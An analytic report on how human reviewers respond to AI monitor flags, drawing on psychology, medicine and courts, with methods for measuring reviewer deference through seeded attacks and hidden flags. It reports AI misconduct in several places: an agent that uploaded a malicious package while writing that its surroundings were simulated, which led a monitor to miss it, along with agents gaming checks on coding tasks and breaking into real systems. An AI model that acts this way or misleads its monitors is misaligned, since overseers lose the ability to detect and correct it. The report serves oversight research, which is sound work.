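| Model | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
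| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Across all 22 models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Asking four of these models for evidence reduced misses in all four but raised false alarms in three. A company that asks its monitor to quote evidence may get flags that are quicker to check but more often wrong.

About 70% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's flags were right in the verdict-only version, because half of the responses were bad. If only one session in 10,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 4,200 would be right.

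That calculation is too pessimistic about the monitors companies use. Yang and colleagues tested mostly cheap models, all of which are now old, and many of the harmless responses came from requests that tempted a model to cheat. Responses to ordinary requests should look less suspicious. The monitor Anthropic described in April flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.2% of the harmless traffic.

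Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to recognise insecure code. After training, it missed almost none of these cases, down from 59%, but it missed 86% of cases where a model had gamed the check on a coding task, up from 49%. A monitor's good record on familiar misbehaviour is therefore a poor reason to trust it on an unfamiliar kind.

Serious incidents can be rare. In Anthropic's wider search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, Claude reviewed 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. Anthropic found four incidents involving seven test runs, or roughly one run for every 1.3 million transcripts reviewed. At half an hour each, people would have needed 4.6 million hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts.

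The scan that chose those transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are common and usually innocent, so the low yield doesn't mean it worked badly. The company was looking for cases at least as severe as those it already knew about, so the four incidents are not a count of all misbehaviour. But a reviewer who received such transcripts without a second AI stage could work for years and never see a real case.

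### How people search for things that are rarely there

When psychologists ask people to look for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumour in a scan, people miss a larger share of the targets if targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share missed rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. Training doesn't prevent the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers.

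The leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they demand more evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same, and they usually raise fewer false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues put more weight on attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), after studying 60 people who searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time.

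A reviewer who demands more evidence is partly following the escalation rule. The same suspicious detail is weaker evidence of misbehaviour when misbehaviour is rare, so a sensible reviewer will dismiss more cases. This becomes a mistake when missing a case would do so much harm that even a small chance of misbehaviour justifies escalating. Mind wandering is harder to defend, because the reviewer misses evidence that would have been convincing.

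For reviewers of flags, the relevant rate is the share of cases in their own queue that are real. In the invented example, that share is under 1% without the filter and 29% with it. A good filter may therefore help reviewers stay alert as well as save them time.

Feedback may also change the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks did the opposite and began to count milder examples as targets. A reviewer who has seen no sabotage for months might treat an untidy report as an attempt to hide something.

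Reviewers of AI flags are in neither situation, because they usually learn only about their needless escalations. This feedback would probably make them more reluctant to escalate, since it reminds them of only one type of mistake. That is an inference, but it fits experiments in which exaggerated feedback about missed targets made people report more targets.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, added a machine's warnings to a search for rare targets. In each of four experiments, 36 to 39 volunteers looked for simulated cancers in 300 breast scans, 30 of which contained one. A computer message marked 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy scans, so only 18% of its warnings were right. People still relied on the messages too much and made more errors when the machine was wrong. People can therefore over-rely on a machine even when most of its warnings are wrong, contrary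 to what one might expect from the research on pilots and doctors.

The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present") and appeared only as a warning, with no message on the other scans. They were not experts and judged each scan from a single image. A reviewer has a long transcript and can ask the engineer a question, so these effects may differ in size for reviewers.

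### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a new prescription could interact badly with another drug. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 of these alerts at one hospital, and doctors overrode 92% of them. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

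One explanation is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because they see so many. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can make overriding a habit, so clinicians also overlook alerts that could have prevented harm.

But a high override rate can also be correct. The review describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A 92% override rate would have been correct there if doctors overrode only the insignificant alerts, but if they chose at random, they would also have overridden about 92% of the important ones. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to raise 75% fewer alerts, after which staff accepted it more readily.

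Doctors respond differently to a more specific warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% otherwise.

These doctors seem to have overridden alerts selectively. A patient's earlier use of the drug is an understandable reason to override, though it doesn't prove that the overrides were safe. The acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024. Virginia's judges paid less attention to their risk score over time, but this alert shows that such a decline isn't inevitable.

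Low trust in a machine can lead to opposite behaviour in different jobs. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people searched scans more thoroughly after researchers described the computer aid as less accurate. The people searching had to judge every scan anyway, so doubting the aid led them to look harder. A doctor who doubts a drug alert can close it and carry on with the prescription. Reviewers of AI flags are more like the scan readers if they must record a judgement on the transcript, and more like the doctor if they can close a flag with one click.

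### The Swedish mammography trial

People and AI can work well together even when what they are looking for is rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden that compared breast screening by radiologists who used AI with the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

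This is stronger evidence about real work than the laboratory studies, because the radiologists were professionals and the patients were real. Cancer is also rare in screening, occurring in well under 1% of cases. The machine's accuracy may explain much of the difference. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that computer aids reduce the low-prevalence effect when they are right and increase missed cancers when they are wrong. Patterson and Kunar's simulated aid was right on only two thirds of scans.

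The trial is a hopeful precedent for AI oversight, but radiologists have advantages that reviewers of AI flags lack. A biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious patch is cancer, and a missed cancer often becomes apparent later. Developers can use those results to improve the AI, and hospitals can use them to check the radiologists. Reviewers may also have to assess a flagged AI's own explanation of why its behaviour was harmless, a problem radiologists don't face with tumours.

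### Other differences between courts and AI oversight

Even if misbehaviour by agents were as common as trouble among defendants, reviewers would work under different conditions from judges.

| Difference | In court | In AI oversight | Likely effect on deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases people see | Nearly every defendant, with a low or high score | Only flagged cases that pass the filter | More, because nobody checks the monitor's silence |
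| Whether the truth comes out | Often, if the judge releases the defendant | Often after an escalation, seldom after a dismissal | Less deference to flags over time |
| Whether the accused can mislead people or the machine | The score uses recorded facts, though a defendant may mislead the judge | The monitor and the reviewer may both read the agent's own account | Less deference to correct flags, and more missed cases |
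| Who stands accused | A person who may go to jail | A machine | Probably more deference to flags |

A judge can detain someone the algorithm would release, but a reviewer can't escalate a session that never reaches the queue. In the invented example, even a perfect reviewer would miss 19 of the 100 bad sessions for this reason.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can also mistake an ordinary detail for a suspicious one. In the credential case, the agent left the login out of its final report. If agents leave routine logins out of thousands of harmless reports, the omission means very little. A reviewer who never reads harmless sessions can't know this, and may accept the flag because the omission seems to confirm it.

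#### When the agent's account is wrong

An agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, whereas a defendant can't change a risk score by giving a persuasive account. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had been told that its security exercise was cut off from the internet, but the connection was open. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

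Anthropic later ran one of its offline monitors on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Written reasoning can also help a monitor detect harm, as in another incident where the monitor probably would have raised no flag if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

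People also gave too much weight to the models' account. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because its models had regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, after more thorough tests, it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

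The company found no evidence that the models were trying to evade oversight, so an account can mislead people without any plan to deceive them. Specialists made the first assessment, and they were examining a handful of serious cases, though in a hurry. A reviewer with dozens of routine flags would have less chance to discover that an agent's explanation was wrong.

#### Judging a machine instead of a person

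The lie-detection experiments did not settle whether people accuse machines more readily than they accuse other people. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) comes closer to an answer, because it compares how teachers check marks they believe came from a machine or a person. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist of which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

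| Average distance from the correct mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 was too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| The 5 was too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the correct mark, so on average about half of the harsh error remained. Teachers corrected harsh marks less when the marks came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the extra error at 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.50. For lenient marks they found no clear difference, but the interval included sizeable effects in both directions.

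Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI marks stand because they thought the AI was competent. This explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when the mark was harsh.

The AI grader resembles a monitor, since it judges someone else's work. If reviewers behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct an unfair flag from a monitor than the same accusation from a colleague. The grader also resembles an agent whose work a person has to check, so people may overlook some of an agent's errors that they would correct in a colleague's work. The teachers never had to decide whether a machine had misbehaved, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat an accused machine.

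### Studies of people who oversee AI agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how people review the same AI agents' work with and without a monitor's flag. That comparison would show most directly how a flag changes a reviewer's judgement. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap in research on human oversight of AI, most of which uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

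The closest studies leave out part of the situation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. People who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The study had no monitor, so it shows why a flag might be useful but not whether people would respond well to one.

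*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which sending people selected cases raised detection of hidden misbehaviour by about 15%, while having them oversee everything did not reliably help. This supports using a monitor to decide what people read, but it is only one comparison. The test also measured how well people and monitors detect misbehaviour together, so it does not show whether reviewers defer to a flag.

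Real work at Anthropic also provides some evidence. The company uses automated monitors to check the environments in which it trains its models, since a flawed environment can teach a model to cheat. In a spring 2026 review, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been.

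These reviewers, whose job was to judge an AI monitor's flags, relied on it too little. Real problems were fairly common in this case, so rarity alone can't explain the under-reliance. The reviewers may have been overloaded, since Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, or their standard for what counted as a flaw may have differed from the monitor's. Anthropic has not said how many correct flags they dismissed or how many false alarms they accepted, so the episode shows that reviewers make this mistake but not that it is their most common one.

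## How to measure and adjust deference in a working pipeline

A company can count its reviewers' mistakes only if it already knows the right answer in some of the cases they judge. AI companies have such cases because they build transcripts of fake attacks to test their monitors, and they could use the same transcripts to test reviewers.

The results would matter beyond the review queue, because companies also use human review to decide whether to trust AI systems as judges. In February, Anthropic said it trusted the Claude models that helped run and score its alignment tests mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing the models' outputs. If those reviewers tended to accept what they read, their review is weaker evidence than it seems.

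### The missing figure

GovAI asks companies to publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each kind of use
- the share of fake attacks that reach human review
- the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks them to make the fake attacks resemble real ones, since the results mean little otherwise.

The share of fake attacks reaching reviewers that they escalate measures the human stage separately, because it excludes attacks that the monitor or the filter missed. Two hypothetical companies could each catch 65% of fake attacks overall, even if their reviewers escalate different shares of the ones they see.

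| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the monitor flags | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged attacks that survive the filter | 90% | 76% |
| Surviving attacks that reviewers escalate | 80% | 95% |
| Attacks caught overall | 65% | 65% |

The last row is the product of the other three. Company A should work on its reviewers and Company B on its filter, but neither could tell that from the overall figure.

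The escalation figure measures only under-reliance, though, because a reviewer who escalated everything without reading it would score 100%. To detect over-reliance, a company also has to measure how many known false alarms its reviewers escalate, and none of GovAI's four figures measures this.

Anthropic has since tested its filtering stage. According to thezvi, its August report shows that the stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards many real positives, including most of them in two cases. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of attacks that reviewers escalate, although OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) covers the human response and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

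IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's moderate alerts, including the many that colleagues set off as tests, went to the company's safety and security teams for review. Because those colleagues knew what they had done, OpenAI could work out how often reviewers recognised a correct alert, if it has kept a record of the reviewers' decisions.

### Seeded cases

Airports have long used a version of this test called threat image projection. Software in an X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial, whether or not they spotted it. The airport learns how often its screeners find these threats, and the screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

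An inserted gun tests whether a screener can find a threat, but not whether they defer to a machine that flags one. To measure deference, a company therefore needs seeded cases that carry a flag, some in which the agent misbehaved and others in which the flag is a false alarm.

The company can make the first kind by editing transcripts of real work. Anthropic did this on a small scale in February, when it hand-edited five real transcripts that offered good opportunities for malicious actions. For the second kind, the company can use old flags that later proved harmless, such as a credential case where the engineer has confirmed that the agent had permission. Running every transcript through the real monitor would ensure that reviewers see the same kind of flag they see in ordinary work.

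The company also has to choose where to insert the cases. An attack inserted at the start tests the whole pipeline, but the filter may discard it before a person sees it. Inserting attacks directly into the review queue always tests a reviewer, but some of them may be subtler than those that normally get through the filter. Reporting the two results separately avoids confusing them.

Seeded cases show how often reviewers follow correct flags and how often they follow incorrect ones, which the overall follow rate combines into one number. They also show how long reviewers take to decide. But they can't show whether a reviewer would have made the same decision without the flag, or how reviewers would handle a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to fake.

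A low score can have several causes. Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. For example, more training will not help reviewers who miss an attack because the summary left out the crucial command.

### If reviewers recognise the tests

Reviewers may learn to spot seeded cases. They would then catch nearly all the fake attacks while continuing to miss real ones, and the high catch rate would falsely reassure the company.

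This could easily happen with the transcripts companies have now. In Anthropic's largest test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. Someone who reads real logs every week might notice the difference. A team that reads only 50 transcripts a week may also be so small that it includes the people who wrote the attacks.

A company can check whether seeded cases are recognisable by mixing them with real ones and asking people to guess which are which. If people do much better than chance, the seeded cases need more work. Edited transcripts of real work should be harder to recognise than wholly invented transcripts, because most of the text is genuine. People who don't review flags should write the seeded cases, and the company should retire each case after a reviewer has seen it.

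Reviewers may also behave differently because they know that tests exist. Airport screeners know this too, and if it keeps them alert, the airport benefits. The measured catch rate is then a fair estimate while the tests continue, but if a company stops testing after a month, the estimate may be too high for the period that follows.

A more serious danger is that a reviewer mistakes a real attack for a test. OpenAI's reviewers would have had some reason to do so, since many of their moderate alerts came from colleagues' tests. Reviewers should therefore escalate every suspicious case in the normal way, and someone else should intercept the seeded ones before an investigation begins.

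If the company uses the scores to punish reviewers for missing seeded attacks and never tests them on false alarms, they can protect themselves by escalating everything.

### Hiding the flag at random

A company can measure how a flag affects reviewers by withholding it from some cases at random, as the Dane County trial withheld risk scores from a judge. Reviewers would read a mix of flagged and unflagged transcripts, and a computer would randomly show or hide the flag on each flagged one. Apart from chance, any difference in how often reviewers escalate the transcripts with visible flags and those with hidden flags should come from seeing the flag.

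Combining this with seeded cases would show whether the flag helps. The results below are invented.

| Share that reviewers escalate | Flag hidden | Flag shown | Effect of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misbehaviour | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| False alarms | 10% | 40% | +30 points |

These reviewers defer to the flag slightly more when it is wrong than when it is right. If 29% of flags are right, as in the filtered queue described earlier, showing the flag on 100 cases catches about 7 more real ones and adds about 21 needless escalations. The flag is then still worth showing if missing a real case is more than about three times as bad as a needless escalation.

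Without seeded cases, the experiment would still show how much the flag influences people, but not whether it improves their decisions. It also can't show why they follow the flag. They might trust the monitor or want the reputational cover that a flag gives them.

Hiding flags on real cases is risky because a reviewer might dismiss an attack that the flag would have helped them notice. The company can reduce this risk by revealing the flag after the reviewer decides and letting them change their decision. Alternatively, it can hide only the severity rating, so the reviewer still knows the monitor flagged the case. This is safer and requires no unflagged transcripts, but it measures only the rating's influence.

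### Judgements before and after the flag

If reviewers record one judgement before they see the flag and another afterwards, the company can measure how far each person moves. Psychologists who study advice call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a reviewer reads the credential transcript and puts the chance of misbehaviour at 20%. The monitor then gives 80%, and the reviewer changes their answer to 50%. They moved 30 of a possible 60 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the monitor, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its answer. A negative weight means they moved away from it, as many people did when an AI system told them a statement was a lie.

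The measure is unreliable when the two already agree or nearly agree. If the reviewer starts at 80%, the formula divides by zero. If they start at 78% and end at 82%, the weight is 2, although they barely moved. Researchers often leave out such cases or cap the weight at 1. A company should choose its rule before it looks at the results.

The advice must also be on the same scale as the judgement. A suspicion score of 80 out of 100 need not mean an 80% chance of misbehaviour, and where misbehaviour is rare it could mean 1%. A reviewer who sees a score of 80 and keeps their own estimate at 20% may have understood the score correctly. If the monitor gives only a flag, the company can instead count how often reviewers who first wanted to dismiss a case decide to escalate it after seeing the flag.

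There is no single correct weight. If the reviewer and the monitor make independent errors of typical size *r* and *m*, and neither tends to err in one direction, then the most accurate average of their estimates gives the monitor a weight of

*r*² / (*r*² + *m*²)

If the monitor's typical error is half as large as the reviewer's, its estimate should get a weight of 0.8, and a reviewer who gives it 0.5 is relying on it too little. This weight assumes that their errors are independent, which they may not be. If both relied on the agent's misleading account, for example, averaging their estimates will not remove the mistake.

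A team doesn't need to know the ideal weight if it compares the weight reviewers give the monitor on seeded attacks, where the monitor is right, with the weight they give it on seeded false alarms, where it is wrong. Reviewers who give it 0.7 on the attacks and 0.2 on the false alarms are judging its advice well, while those who give it 0.5 on both have not noticed when it is wrong.

Asking reviewers for a first judgement will probably also make them defer less during the test than they do in ordinary work, since think-first designs like this one reduced over-reliance in experiments. A company can estimate the difference by skipping the first question in a random half of cases and comparing the final decisions.

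### How many cases a test needs

Small tests can easily mislead. Suppose a company wants to know whether a change has reduced the share of true flags that reviewers dismiss from 20% to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of seeded attacks it needs in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

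where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two dismissal rates. With 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196.

The company therefore needs about 200 seeded cases before the change and 200 after it. At ten a week, that takes 40 weeks. If reviewers spend half an hour on each case, they would spend 200 hours on tests. The ten seeded cases would also make up a fifth of a queue of 50. Telling 20% from 15% would take about 900 cases per group, or more than three years at the same pace. Seeded false alarms would add to these totals.

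A perfect score is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* attacks is (1 − *m*) to the power *n*. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is:

| Seeded attacks, all caught | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Anthropic's monitor caught all five transcripts that the company had edited by hand. Catching five out of five doesn't by itself rule out a 40% miss rate on such attacks, for a monitor or a reviewer.

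These numbers assume that every decision is independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer judges *k* cases, the number of independent cases that *n* decisions are worth is about

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is 0 if a reviewer's decisions are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each reviewer always decides the same way. With 200 decisions from ten reviewers and a *ρ* of 0.1, the test is worth only about 69 independent cases. Judges differed enormously in how often they followed recommendations, so reviewers may too. A company can avoid much of this loss by having every reviewer work under both conditions, for example with the flag shown in some cases and hidden in others, so that it compares each person with themselves.

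A company with few reviewers will therefore detect large problems within months but will rarely detect small ones. Companies could pool their seeded cases and results, but their monitors and reviewers may differ too much for a combined figure to be accurate for any one company.

### Ways to change how reviewers respond

Once a company knows which mistakes its reviewers make, it can choose a remedy. Most remedies reduce one kind of error and risk increasing the other.

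| Change | Error it should reduce | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged cases in the queue | Escalating harmless cases over ordinary details | Missing real cases, because they become rarer in the queue |
| A second reader, where either can escalate | Missing real cases | Escalating false alarms |
| Written reasons for dismissals | Dismissing correct flags carelessly | Escalating false alarms to avoid the writing |
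| Feedback on past decisions | Both, if it covers dismissals as well as escalations | Dismissing correct flags, if it covers only escalations |
| Limits on workload | Both, where haste causes them | Missing real cases that nobody reads |

The evidence for these changes comes mostly from other kinds of work, so a company should test them on its own reviewers before relying on them.

#### Random unflagged cases

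Mixing in unflagged cases would show reviewers what harmless transcripts look like, for example that agents often leave routine logins out of their reports.

There is a good argument for also reviewing outputs that were not flagged. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed some transcripts, which the company discovered only while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents behind the company's higher risk rating all occurred in a type of traffic of which it monitored only 0.2%. thezvi argues that every output, however harmless it looks, should have a small random chance of being checked.

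But people are too slow to do much of this checking. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor missed 10 bad ones among about 990,000 it did not flag. A team that read 50 of those at random each week would find a bad one about every 38 years. Reading random unflagged cases can improve people's judgement of flags, but an AI system has to do any broad search for what the monitor missed.

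#### A second independent reader

Suppose the same example had a second reader who also recognised 80% of the real cases and escalated 10% of the false alarms. More real cases and more false alarms would be escalated if the rule were to escalate disagreements, and fewer of both if the rule were to dismiss them.

| | One reader | Two readers, either can escalate | Two readers, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
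| Real cases escalated, of 81 | 65 | 78 | 52 |
| False alarms escalated, of 200 | 20 | 38 | 2 |

This assumes the readers make independent mistakes. They won't if both read a summary that omits the engineer's permission, or if the second reader knows what the first decided. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs who shared responsibility for the instruments missed as many events as people working alone. Two people who judge the case separately may do better, but in the Swedish mammography trial, the usual two radiologists found fewer cancers than radiologists using AI. A different AI system might therefore be a better second reader than another person, particularly if it reads the original transcript.

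#### Written reasons for dismissals

Virginia's judges had to give written reasons for departing from the sentencing guidelines but not for ignoring the risk score's recommendation, and they followed the guidelines far more often. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that having to give a reason makes people less willing to overrule advice. Giving the reason has to take some effort, since Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation with two words and usually did.

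If reviewers must give a reason only when they dismiss a flag, they have an incentive to escalate whenever they are unsure. The written record adds to this incentive by making a mistaken dismissal easier to trace. A company worried about over-reliance could require a reason for both decisions and ask reviewers to quote the transcript line that led to their decision. A colleague could then check the quotation in seconds, and reviewers could no longer decide from the summary alone.

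#### Feedback on past decisions

Reviewers hear far more about their needless escalations than about the correct flags they dismissed. To correct this imbalance, someone has to re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags. Gaube and colleagues describe layered oversight in which, for example, a senior radiologist audits colleagues' decisions. An AI company could have a second specialist review the sampled flags with the full transcript and more time, but without seeing the first reviewer's decision. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found correct flags that people had dismissed, so such audits can find real mistakes.

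The auditor may also be wrong, especially about subtle misbehaviour that leaves no conclusive evidence. Seeded cases are better for feedback because the answer is certain and reviewers can be told it immediately, as airport screeners are. But reviewers may learn to recognise the features of the fake attacks instead of the signs of real ones.

#### Limits on workload

Gaube and colleagues list time and resources among the organisational conditions that affect oversight. If haste causes the errors, reviewers with fewer cases should make fewer errors of both kinds. Staff at the medical centre that cut its drug alerts accepted the new system more readily, but acceptance alone doesn't show that they made better decisions.

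A company can limit the workload by leaving some flags unread or by filtering more of them out. Either way, it can miss real cases, and the reviewers' scores won't reflect those misses. Suppose the monitor in the example had a filter like the one thezvi describes, which cut false alarms by a factor of 185 and, in the worst cases, discarded most of the real positives. About 54 of the 9,999 false alarms would reach the reviewers, along with fewer than 45 of the 90 correct flags. The reviewers would read about a hundred cases instead of ten thousand, and nearly half could be real. But even if they never made a mistake, the company would catch fewer than 45 of the 100 bad sessions, while it would catch 65 with the gentler filter and the less accurate reviewer.
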